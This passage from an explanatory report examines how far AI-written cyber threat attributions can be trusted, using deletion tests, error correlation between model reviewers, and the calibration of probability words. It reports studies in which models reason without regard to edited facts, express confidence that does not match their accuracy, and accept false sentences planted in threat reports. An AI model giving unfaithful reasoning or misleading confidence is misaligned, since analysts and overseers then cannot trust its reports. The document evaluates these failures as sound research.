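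Pan and Pan also warn against testing only the cases that a model got right. In their main experiment, on arithmetic, this made the model's reasoning look 7.4 percentage points more faithful than it was. A company that ran the test only on its successful attributions could overestimate faithfulness in the same way.

### Deletion tests in other fields

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on cyber attributions. The closest test is in fact-checking. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models claims such as "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", along with numbered Wikipedia sentences. The models judged whether the sentences supported or refuted each claim and cited the ones they had relied on. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, doing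 this four times. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information".

The last two columns show accuracy after the deletions as a share of the original accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share left after first deletion | Share left after fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
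| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama with ordinary extra training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama trained on deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Some of this persistence is legitimate, because another sentence may still support the same claim after the first is deleted. That could explain much of Gemini's result, since its share fell to 2% when the researchers deleted more. It doesn't explain the result for the Llama model with ordinary extra training, which hardly ever changed its verdict however much they deleted. The version trained on deletions found about as much of the relevant evidence, but gave up its verdict almost every time.

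One of the two retrained models depended on its evidence and the other hardly did, but they were equally accurate, so an accuracy test could not have distinguished them. However, all these models are old, and models are more likely to answer from memory about well-known facts than about a new intrusion.

For *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited the facts in medical exam questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. In an average of 72.9% of cases across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit.

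Two doctors checked 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were mostly right not to change it. It is more worrying that the reasoning ignored the new facts. A reviewer can check a threat assessment for the same problem by changing the attackers' working hours in the logs from morning to evening and seeing whether the new matrix still refers to the morning.

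A model can also respond correctly much more often to edits that should not change its answer than to edits that should. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a trained agent responded correctly to 92% of rewordings but only 69% of deletions and other edits that changed the meaning.

### When the conclusion doesn't move

If the company deletes the forged metadata and N stays at 23%, the conclusion evidently did not depend on the metadata in the way the matrix implied. The conclusion could still be correct, and the test does not show what the model relied on instead. The model may have recalled a similar case or found the same information in another document.

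Failures like this are common, so a single one shouldn't cause alarm. In *SELD* (2026), researchers deleted either a key sentence or an unimportant one, and in 63–78% of the pairs neither deletion changed the answer. They conclude that an unchanged answer "says little about the evidence". It helps to compare probabilities as well as names. Without the code overlap, Group R should still be the leading suspect, but N should fall from 23% to 15%. A tester who recorded only the leading suspect's name would miss that drop.

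The next step is to delete all three items, which should return N to its starting probability of 50%. If the model still strongly favours R, something other than the evidence is producing the answer, perhaps the model's training or a remark in the prompt. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) found a similar sign of recall in language puzzles. Models still answered some of the puzzles after researchers had deleted the examples needed to solve them. Until the company finds the cause, the reviewer should treat the draft as a list of leads and base the judgement on the rows they have checked.

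Passing the test shows that the conclusion depends on a row, but the row may be false. If the model had misread the metadata, N could still jump to 77% when the company deleted it. But to run the test, someone has to find the metadata in the case file, and if it isn't there, they learn that the model made it up.

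## Whether a second model counts as a second analyst

After a deletion test, somebody still has to notice when a row is wrong. Intelligence agencies try to catch such errors with devil's advocacy, peer review, and rival teams that analyse the same evidence separately. These methods work only if the second analyst makes different mistakes from the first. A company can cheaply have one model check another's draft, so it needs to know how often the two models make the same mistakes.

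### Real and assigned dissent

Even among people, disagreement helps less when someone has been told to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared real dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. Real dissenters did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people came up with. The experiment did not measure whether people's judgements were right.

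Nemeth and her co-authors describe an earlier study in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Artner and colleagues also mention research in which devil's advocacy sometimes increased confidence in the preferred hypothesis.

Sincere and role-played dissent have different effects even when the arguments are the same. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants who favoured low compensation in a legal case read identical arguments for a high award from a dissenter who was either sincere or playing a role. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that sincere disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

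Assigned dissent still has some value. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups using dialectical inquiry, which sets two opposing plans against each other. Both methods assign the disagreement, so this doesn't contradict Nemeth's result.

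A model told to criticise a draft is playing a role, and it may not keep to it. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) gave models a fact-check and then had them assess political statements as a critic, a neutral judge or a charitable reader. Another model classified the stance of each text. The critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept to its role in 80% of texts. It sometimes endorsed a claim it was supposed to attack, such as the mainstream economic view that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants. The charitable reader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept to its role in only 10%, partly because its instructions put the fact-check first.

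A critic that stops objecting when the evidence is clear is more informative than one that objects to everything. But a model's training partly determines which evidence it treats as clear, so a critic built on the same model that wrote the draft may stop objecting on exactly the points where both are wrong.

### Measuring shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one, covering 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

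The other common measure is error correlation. Researchers mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate the marks of two models. The result is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. From the average correlation r among k models, they can estimate how many independent models the group is worth:

Effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

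Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was .39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

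Newer models are no more independent than older ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Models sometimes give the same wrong answer because the question is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found this for some of the questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Such flaws probably inflate the correlations somewhat but are unlikely to explain all of them.

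### Two reviewers

Suppose a month's drafts contain 100 errors, and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. The share that gets past both is:

Missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If an assessment contains 100 errors and each reviewer alone would miss 20% of them, the first reviewer leaves 20. If the reviewers are independent, the second catches 16 of those 20, leaving four. If the second instead misses 70% of what the first missed, the second catches only six, leaving 14.

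Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the problem, because the second reviewer misses 20 errors in both cases. When the reviewers' misses are correlated, the first reviewer also missed 14 of those 20. The company has to plant the same errors in drafts for both reviewers and count the ones that neither finds.

The 70% figure corresponds to an error correlation of (.14 − .04) ÷ (.20 × .80), or about .63, slightly higher than Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models. The table applies their correlations to the example. Their models were comparing answers, not reviewing threat reports, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

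| Pair of reviewers | Error correlation | Errors missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one | .07 | 5 |
| Leading models from different developers | .42 | 11 |
| Two of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | .56 | 13 |
| The example above | .63 | 14 |

The second row assumes that the small model is as good a reviewer as the leading one, which is rarely true.

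### One model in several roles

The easiest arrangement is to give copies of one model different instructions, as Dimyanoglu did with his team of analysts, but this adds little independence. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, and the effective number of judges hardly changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation from .39 to .46. If structured techniques have the same effect, giving every model the same written procedure could make their errors more alike.

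Giving the copies different personalities can make them less accurate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small open-weight models in debating teams, using personas that included a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on three of the tests, and more varied personas recovered part of the loss. An analyst persona would presumably do less harm than a Zen master, but nothing in these results suggests that it would make a copy count as a second analyst.

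### Several models from one or more developers

In measurements, models from different developers make only slightly different mistakes, even though they differ in training data and methods.

| Test | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: choosing the better answer | .40 | .42 |
| Kohli: relations between sentences | .44 | .39 |
| Chen: general questions | .53 | .46 |
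| Chen: harder questions | .40 | .38 |

The last two rows come from Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so voting among them could not have produced a correct answer to any of those.

Different AI models also make the same mistakes in professional fields. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a small test with difficult medical cases, seven AI systems all missed the second fracture on a hip X-ray. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model.

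Results were somewhat better in the experiment that most resembles reviewing a draft. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together the two models found 85, while two fresh sessions of Claude found 64. Claude and GPT-5.4 left 65 errors undetected between them, whereas two independent reviewers with the same success rates would have left about 54.

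The gain may not have come from using a different developer's model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring program also compared the reviews with an answer key in Korean, while most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered Claude's scores.

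A different model can also raise new false alarms. About 9% of the false alarms in Song's experiment seemed to come from gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge, most often when it flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. In threat analysis, a reviewing model with older training data could flag new malware as made up.

Pairing strong models with weak ones added the most independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed group did best. A weak reviewer is therefore more useful for flagging possible errors for someone to check than for casting an equal vote.

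### Debate and voting

In a majority vote, the models answer separately and the most common answer wins. In a debate, they read one another's answers and may change their own before the vote. Both usually beat a single answer from the same model, but most of the improvement comes from having several answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a model favours the right answer by three to two, or 60%, and then sees an answer from a copy that is also right 60% of the time. A right answer from the copy raises the model's probability of a right answer to four in six (67%), and a wrong one lowers it to three in six (50%). The average is .60 × .67 + .40 × .50, which is still 60%. Debate can change individual answers, but in this theory it doesn't make them more accurate on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026)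 describes a rival theory in which debate can beat a vote under certain conditions.

The table compares average accuracy. For Choi and colleagues, it shows the best debate format they tried. Ferreira and colleagues let the voters produce as many answers in total as the debaters.

| Experiment | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues: five copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4% | 69.9% |
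| Ferreira and colleagues: three copies of one model | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues: three different models | 89.4% | 88.4% |

Debate sometimes beats voting. On a test of common-sense questions, the copies of Qwen scored 85.7% after debating and 83.0% by voting. However, Ferreira and colleagues found that voting was better on questions of the same kind, and in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate among different small models always lowered accuracy on such questions.

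A success in forecasting is more relevant, because forecasting is closer to threat assessment than school mathematics is. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 real events separately, then read one another's forecasts and reasoning and revise their own. They compared each group's median forecast before and after the exchange. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from the same information, the exchange improved their score by about 4%. Three copies of one model got slightly worse, though that could be chance. The gain is small, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant.

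Ferreira and colleagues also found that mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 43%. Voting still did better than the mixed teams overall, so an exchange between different models can correct mistakes without being the best use of the same budget. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, so a company that wants to try debate should stop after one round. It should also keep the original answers so that a reader can see whether a model initially blamed someone else.

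### What model reviewers can offer

Model reviewers have some practical advantages over people, even if they are not fully independent. They cost little, so a company can have every draft reviewed instead of only a sample. It can also use them to raise objections, which is an unpopular job for a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that human devil's advocates often argue weakly for positions they don't hold, and that colleagues may dislike them for constantly disagreeing.

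A model also has no career to protect, so it has less reason than a junior analyst to defer to a senior one. But models tend to agree with their users, and one might still defer if the prompt names the head of research as the draft's author. The company can avoid this risk by leaving the author's name and rank out of the prompt.

Hiding the draft's conclusion is probably the most useful option. Unlike a colleague who has heard in a meeting that Group N is the suspect, a new session of a model can start from the case file alone. It can then give its own probabilities, and the company can investigate any large difference from the draft. Song mentions an earlier pilot in which reviewing models that could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them. This supports hiding the conclusion, but only weakly. Song's main experiment instead withheld the original request for the work, which made no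 clear difference to GPT-5.4's results.

### When both reviewers read the same report

Even models with quite different training will make the same mistake if they rely on the same false source. Suppose ten of the 100 errors come from a vendor's report that both reviewers trust, so both miss all ten. Each also misses ten of the other 90 errors, independently of the other. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but both miss the ten errors from the report and, on average, about one more, for a total of about 11 instead of the four expected if all their misses were independent.

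Replacing the second model would not help with those ten errors. Giving the second reviewer different evidence might, such as the victim's original logs instead of the vendor's summary. Schneider and Schramm gave each model different background facts, but the facts did not make the forecasts more accurate, so the experiment could not show whether separate sources help. A second vendor's report might also help, but vendors' coverage overlaps so little that a routine case may not have one. A famous attack usually has several reports, but both models may have learned the same published attribution in training, and withholding the report would not remove that knowledge.

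## Whether probability words carry information when a model writes them

Given the same file, one model may write that Group N was "likely" responsible and another that it was "very likely" responsible. A company can put the American scale in the prompt and have every draft follow it. But the words help a reader only if the model interprets them as people do, uses stronger words for answers to which it assigns a higher probability, and is right about as often as the words imply. A model can interpret the words as people do and still do badly on the other two conditions.

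### What models take the words to mean

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. The human figures for comparison came from a review of 20 earlier studies.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and generally rated the others somewhat higher. The biggest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about 50%. The American scale leaves it out and the British one has only "realistic possibility", so a company that enforces either scale avoids using "possible" on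 its own.

If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the percentages assigned to them would add up to 100. People's add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models treat the words more nearly as opposites. A reader who sees "another attack is unlikely" may therefore imagine a slightly lower risk than the percentage the model assigns to "unlikely". That gap is small compared with the American band for the word, which is 25 points wide.

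Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave the model a number and asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate query what number the word represented. If a model calls 83 "very likely" and then puts "very likely" at 90, the error is 7 points.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
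| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Answering 50 every time | 25.0 |

Some error is unavoidable because there are fewer words than numbers. Suppose a perfectly consistent writer uses only the seven American bands and reads each one as its midpoint. A band w points wide covers w% of the numbers and has an average error of w/4, so the average error across the whole scale is 4.6 points. GPT-5.5's average error was about the same.

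When Petridis and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to explain its numbers, it sometimes reversed the scale, and in one case it gave "impossible" a 90% chance. A company that uses a strong model for the analysis and a cheap one for the write-up could publish the opposite of the strong model's conclusion.

An earlier study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024, later published in *npj Complexity*), found less agreement with people. It compared models with 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from people's, though the two matched on "almost certain" and "about even". These models are now very old. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because a shift of 5 or 10 points can be statistically significant and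 still leave the words in the right order.

Tang and colleagues also found that the language of the prompt matters. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, which is a reason to be careful with hedges in translated threat reports.

Context can also distort how a model reads probability words. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but much less. A model that has seen hundreds of reports about Group N might therefore read a vendor's "likely N" as stronger than the same vendor's "likely R". A program could prevent this by replacing the vendor's words with numbers from a fixed table before the model reads them.

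### Whether the words match the model's internal confidence

A model's internal confidence is how strongly its own calculations favour an answer, whatever words it uses. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate it, often by asking the same question many times. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had each model answer every question another 20 times. A second model then compared each new answer with each sentence of the original:

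Internal confidence = 1 − (1/20) × Σ xₖ

Here xₖ is 0 if new answer k agrees with the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither. Suppose a sentence in a draft names Group N as the attacker. Of 20 new answers, 13 also name Group N, five name a different attacker and two name none. The internal confidence is 1 − (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/20, or .70.

The second model also scores how decisive each sentence would sound to a person, from 0 to 1. For a text with L sentences, the two scores give:

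Faithfulness = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Faithfulness here concerns the model's wording, not its reasoning. In Liu and Cohan's checks, sentences with "likely" had an average decisiveness of .71 and those with "almost certain" .93. If the model's internal confidence is .70, "likely" scores .99 for faithfulness and "almost certain" scores .77. Wording unrelated to confidence would score about .50, so a score of .77 is weaker than it looks.

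A model could do badly on this measure just by using probability words in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 90%, a reader who knew this could adjust for it. Liu and Cohan therefore calculated the average internal confidence behind each expression, for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

The models did not use the expressions with consistent meanings of their own either. Within one set of questions, an expression's average internal confidence predicted the confidence behind new answers with a typical error of .08 to .16, depending on the model. On a different set, the error rose to between .12 and .29. Average confidence also varied little between expressions, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of the mean.

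For most models, the order of the expressions looked fairly stable across sets of questions, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. The table shows how well the order on one set matched the order on another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | All sentences | Hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .86 | .39 |
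| Qwen3-32B | .88 | .27 |
| Qwen3-4B | .79 | .47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | .77 | .78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .46 | .18 |

For most of these models, then, the presence of a hedge carries some information, but the choice of hedge carries much less. This is discouraging for a seven-step scale, although Liu and Cohan let the models choose their own expressions, and a model with a fixed scale in its prompt might do better. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, the expressions became even harder to tell apart, with Llama's spread falling from 29% of the mean to 13%.

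In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated the internal confidence of models that write out long reasoning. They used three methods, based on the model's internal activity, the probabilities it gave to each next word, and repeated sampling. The estimates often differed for the same text. Decisiveness had a correlation of .63 with confidence estimated from word probabilities, but only .10 with confidence estimated from sampling. Any single faithfulness score, including those in Liu and Cohan's study, therefore depends heavily on how confidence is estimated.

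Gani and colleagues also compared two models with versions given extra training on long examples of reasoning. These are the results on graduate-level science questions, with internal confidence estimated from the models' internal activity.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness, before and after | .80 → .46 | .96 → .58 |
| Internal confidence | .84 → .89 | .91 → .93 |
| Faithfulness | .82 → .53 | .88 → .64 |

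The training made both models sound much more hesitant, while their internal confidence rose slightly. They had adopted the style of a careful thinker, with self-questioning and corrections, but it no longer reflected how settled the answer was. Training is a much stronger intervention than a prompt, but an instruction to write like an intelligence analyst could plausibly have a similar effect. When Gani and colleagues prompted reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully, average faithfulness hardly changed.

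### How often the judgements are right

A model whose probability words faithfully reflect its internal confidence could still be wrong most of the time. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* warns that asking a model the same question repeatedly measures its confidence in itself, and that even the most impressive model may be confidently wrong. Someone has to compare the model's probability words with actual outcomes to learn how much information they carry.

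Suppose a company has a model make 300 forecasts in American terms and waits to see which come true. The numbers are invented.

| Term | Times used | Came true | American range |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlikely | 80 | 30% | 20–45% |
| likely | 100 | 61% | 55–80% |
| very likely | 80 | 63% | 80–95% |
| almost certain | 40 | 85% | 95–99% |

Forecasts labelled "unlikely" or "likely" came true about as often as those words imply. Those labelled "very likely" came true less often than the term implies, at about the same rate as the "likely" ones, so the "very" adds nothing. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the shortfall, because with 80 forecasts the standard error is only about 5 points. The company could treat "likely" and "very likely" as both meaning about 62%.

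Researchers often sum up such a table in one number:

Expected calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |share that came true − stated probability|

Here n is the number of forecasts that use a given term and N is the total number of forecasts. If we take the midpoint of each range as the stated probability, this model's error is .11, mostly from "very likely".

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used a similar approach to refit the value of each expression to a model's record. They chose the values c that minimised the average of:

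−z × ln(c) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − c)

Here z is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If "likely" appears on its own in 40 answers and 26 of them are right, the best value is 26/40, or .65. Duan and colleagues also pulled the values of similar phrases closer together, so that a rare phrase's value would not depend on only two or three answers. The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions.

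| Expression | Fitted to GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.00 | .92 |
| I think | .71 | .63 |
| almost certain | .68 | .92 |
| very likely | .36 | .85 |
| likely | .00 | .66 |

It is hard to believe that GPT-4o was always wrong when it wrote "likely", though the fitted values imply this if taken literally. They run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests some rescaling, and with 300 training questions from each dataset, some expressions must have been rare. The order is still striking, since "I think" apparently went with right answers more often than "very likely" did.

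Duan and colleagues got a more reliable result when they measured how often the values ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one, where guessing would score .50. On school mathematics, GPT-4o scored .41 with the human values and about .60 with the fitted ones. On science questions, it scored .70 with the fitted values. GPT-4o's words therefore contained some information about its accuracy, but a reader who took them at face value could be misled.

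A model that is right 70% of the time and always writes "likely" is perfectly calibrated, but the word doesn't help a reviewer find the 30% of judgments that are wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 80 models and found that well-calibrated models were often not good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Hedging words were better calibrated than the percentages the models stated or the probabilities they assigned to the words they generated, so replacing words with numbers doesn't necessarily help. The models also estimated their uncertainty better on reasoning questions than on knowledge questions, and attribution depends heavily on knowledge of what each group has done before.

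Some models write about as decisively on questions they usually get wrong as on questions they usually get right. In Gani and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 76% of legal questions correctly, but only 6% of the questions in a very hard expert exam. The decisiveness of its written reasoning was .67 on the legal questions and .68 on the exam.

An instruction can also make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate. The Bayesian instruction in Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting experiment moved the models' forecasts to an average of about 20 points from 50%. A well-calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p), so forecasts that far from 50% should average .21 or lower, but these scored roughly .24 to .26, which is worse. ICD 203's requirement for a clear probability could have the same effect.

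### Confidence in threat reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 threat reports. The models had to identify the group responsible, the start of the campaign, the software flaws and the method of attack. In this study, where reports averaged 3,009 words, 76% of extracted items were correct, compared with 83% or more in earlier studies that mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. Long reports mention other groups and older attacks, which the models confused with the case at hand.

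They also repeated identical requests and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. The models were inconsistent and overconfident, and worked examples and extra training only partly helped. A company that asks twice which flaw the attackers used may therefore get two different answers and fix the wrong flaw first. If the model's answer about who the attackers are changes from a government agency to a criminal gang, the company may prepare for the wrong kind of opponent.

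In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested newer models on the same collection of reports: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and, for some tests, GPT-6.1 Sol. The two Flash models typically gave the names they extracted a confidence above 80%, but only 5% to 32% of those names were correct. GPT-6.1 Sol was no better calibrated, with an expected calibration error between .63 and .94, depending on the kind of item.

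These figures look worse than they are, because the answer key lists only the main group, flaws and techniques for each campaign. Qian estimates that about 20% of the extracted items concerned the right incident but were not in the key. About 66% were real names from background passages, and only about 1% had no support in the report. But the models assigned as much confidence to a group mentioned in passing as to the one the report was about.

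Repeating the request gave a better signal. Qian ran each extraction five more times and counted how often each item reappeared. The table shows, for each signal, how many percentage points more accurate the top-ranked 30% of items were than the whole list.

| | Stated confidence | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: groups | 4.2 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek: software flaws | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek: techniques | 6.6 | 15.3 |
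| GLM: groups | 31.9 | 22.5 |
| GLM: software flaws | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| GLM: techniques | 7.6 | 15.7 |

Repetition was better in five of the six rows, so it can help a company decide what to check first. But for groups, the top of the list was unusually bad, and 11 of the first 13 items were errors. A reviewer who didn't check the attributions that came back most consistently would have accepted some of the worst ones.

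Qian then added one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence blamed a different organisation, DeepSeek accepted it in 73% of reports and GLM in 96%. This is partly reasonable, since the task was to extract what the report said. When the sentence expressly said that an invented flaw was unrelated to the attack, DeepSeek still linked the two in 27% of reports and GLM in 4.5%, which is harder to excuse. The models gave the false items they accepted about the same confidence as true ones, and extracted them again in 89% of repeated runs.

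Asking the models to check their own work didn't reliably help. DeepSeek judged 93% of the correct groups to be related to the incident, but also 93% of the wrong groups that the report mentioned. GLM distinguished them better, at 87% and 50%. Qian did not run the false-sentence test on GPT-6.1 Sol, which might be harder to mislead. Still, a false flag or a poisoned report works by giving the model a false statement, and neither stated confidence nor repetition indicated when this had happened.

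### Scoring an attribution that nobody confirms

Qian did not score the models' attribution of whole campaigns, because the names were free text with no comparable answer key. Even scoring the groups named in a report was difficult, because the collection covers 86 groups and 26 of the aliases belong to more than one of them. A simple comparison counted "Winnti Group" as wrong when the key listed "APT41". Once Qian allowed for aliases, the share of DeepSeek's groups counted as correct rose from 39% to 57%, although its answers had not changed.

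An answer key based on published attributions can also be wrong. Suppose each case has two suspects and the key is wrong 10% of the time. One model assigns a 95% probability to each of its answers and is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the key's. It will agree with the key in .95 × .90 + .05 × .10, or 86%, of cases, so it will look overconfident. A second model has memorised the published answers and also assigns each a 95% probability. It will agree with the key every time and so score better than the first model, although it is right in only 90% of cases.

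Cases that governments have confirmed have more reliable answers to score a model against, but they are not typical. The evidence in them tends to be unusually good, so even if a model doesn't remember the answer, its performance on them is a poor guide to how it would do on an obscure intrusion with three weak clues.

A company can instead create cases where it knows the answer. It could hire testers to break into a copy of its network, with some of them imitating a known group, and have the model judge each intrusion from the logs. Unlike forecasts, this tests attribution itself, including resistance to false flags. The testers won't behave exactly like a foreign intelligence service, but the company can at least check whether the judgments the model calls "very likely" are right more often than those it calls "likely".

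It could also compare early drafts with later judgements. After a team like Unit 42 has watched a cluster for months, its analysts have much more evidence. Scoring the first draft against their judgement shows how well the model anticipates a better-informed team. The analysts must not have seen the draft, or the model may get credit for persuading them.

Many other questions in a threat assessment do get an answer:

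- Will the stolen files appear on the criminals' website within 30 days?
- Will the American cybersecurity agency CISA add this flaw to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities by the end of the month?
- Will the victim's logs, when they arrive, show that the intruders entered before 1 March?
- Will a second security company publicly name the same group within six months?

The last question measures whether the two companies agree, which doesn't show that they are right, since the second may copy the first. The question about the logs is more useful than it looks, because it tests part of the reasoning behind an attribution and may have an answer within days.

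A model's good record on such questions is only weak evidence that it will be reliable on attribution. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a word varied with the kind of question, and Qian found that confidence thresholds set on one collection of reports did not carry over to newer ones. A company that learns how often a model is right when it calls a data leak "likely" should not assume the same accuracy when the model says a government was "likely" behind an attack.

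### What ICD 203 wording changes

None of these experiments gave a model ICD 203's scale and then measured whether its judgements improved. Indirect evidence suggests that the scale mostly improves the vocabulary. The larger models already interpret the words well enough to follow the scale, but they have difficulty matching the words to their confidence and their accuracy. Prompts meant to match the words to confidence have mostly changed how their answers sound.

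ICD 203 wording is still useful because it makes correction possible, though it doesn't correct anything by itself. The company can enter a judgement that an attack is "likely within 90 days" in a table like the one above, and then correct the model's probabilities or stop using the model's stronger terms.

The company could also have a program choose the probability word instead of the model. It could average the model's probabilities from several runs, adjust the average for how accurate the model's past estimates were, and have the program insert the matching term. Each word would then come from a known number, and two drafts with the same number would always use the same word.

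Repeated runs can't establish analytic confidence, though. Qian's false items kept coming back, but each rested on a single planted sentence, which an analyst would have to rate as a low-confidence basis. Someone who has looked at the sources should therefore assign the rating.

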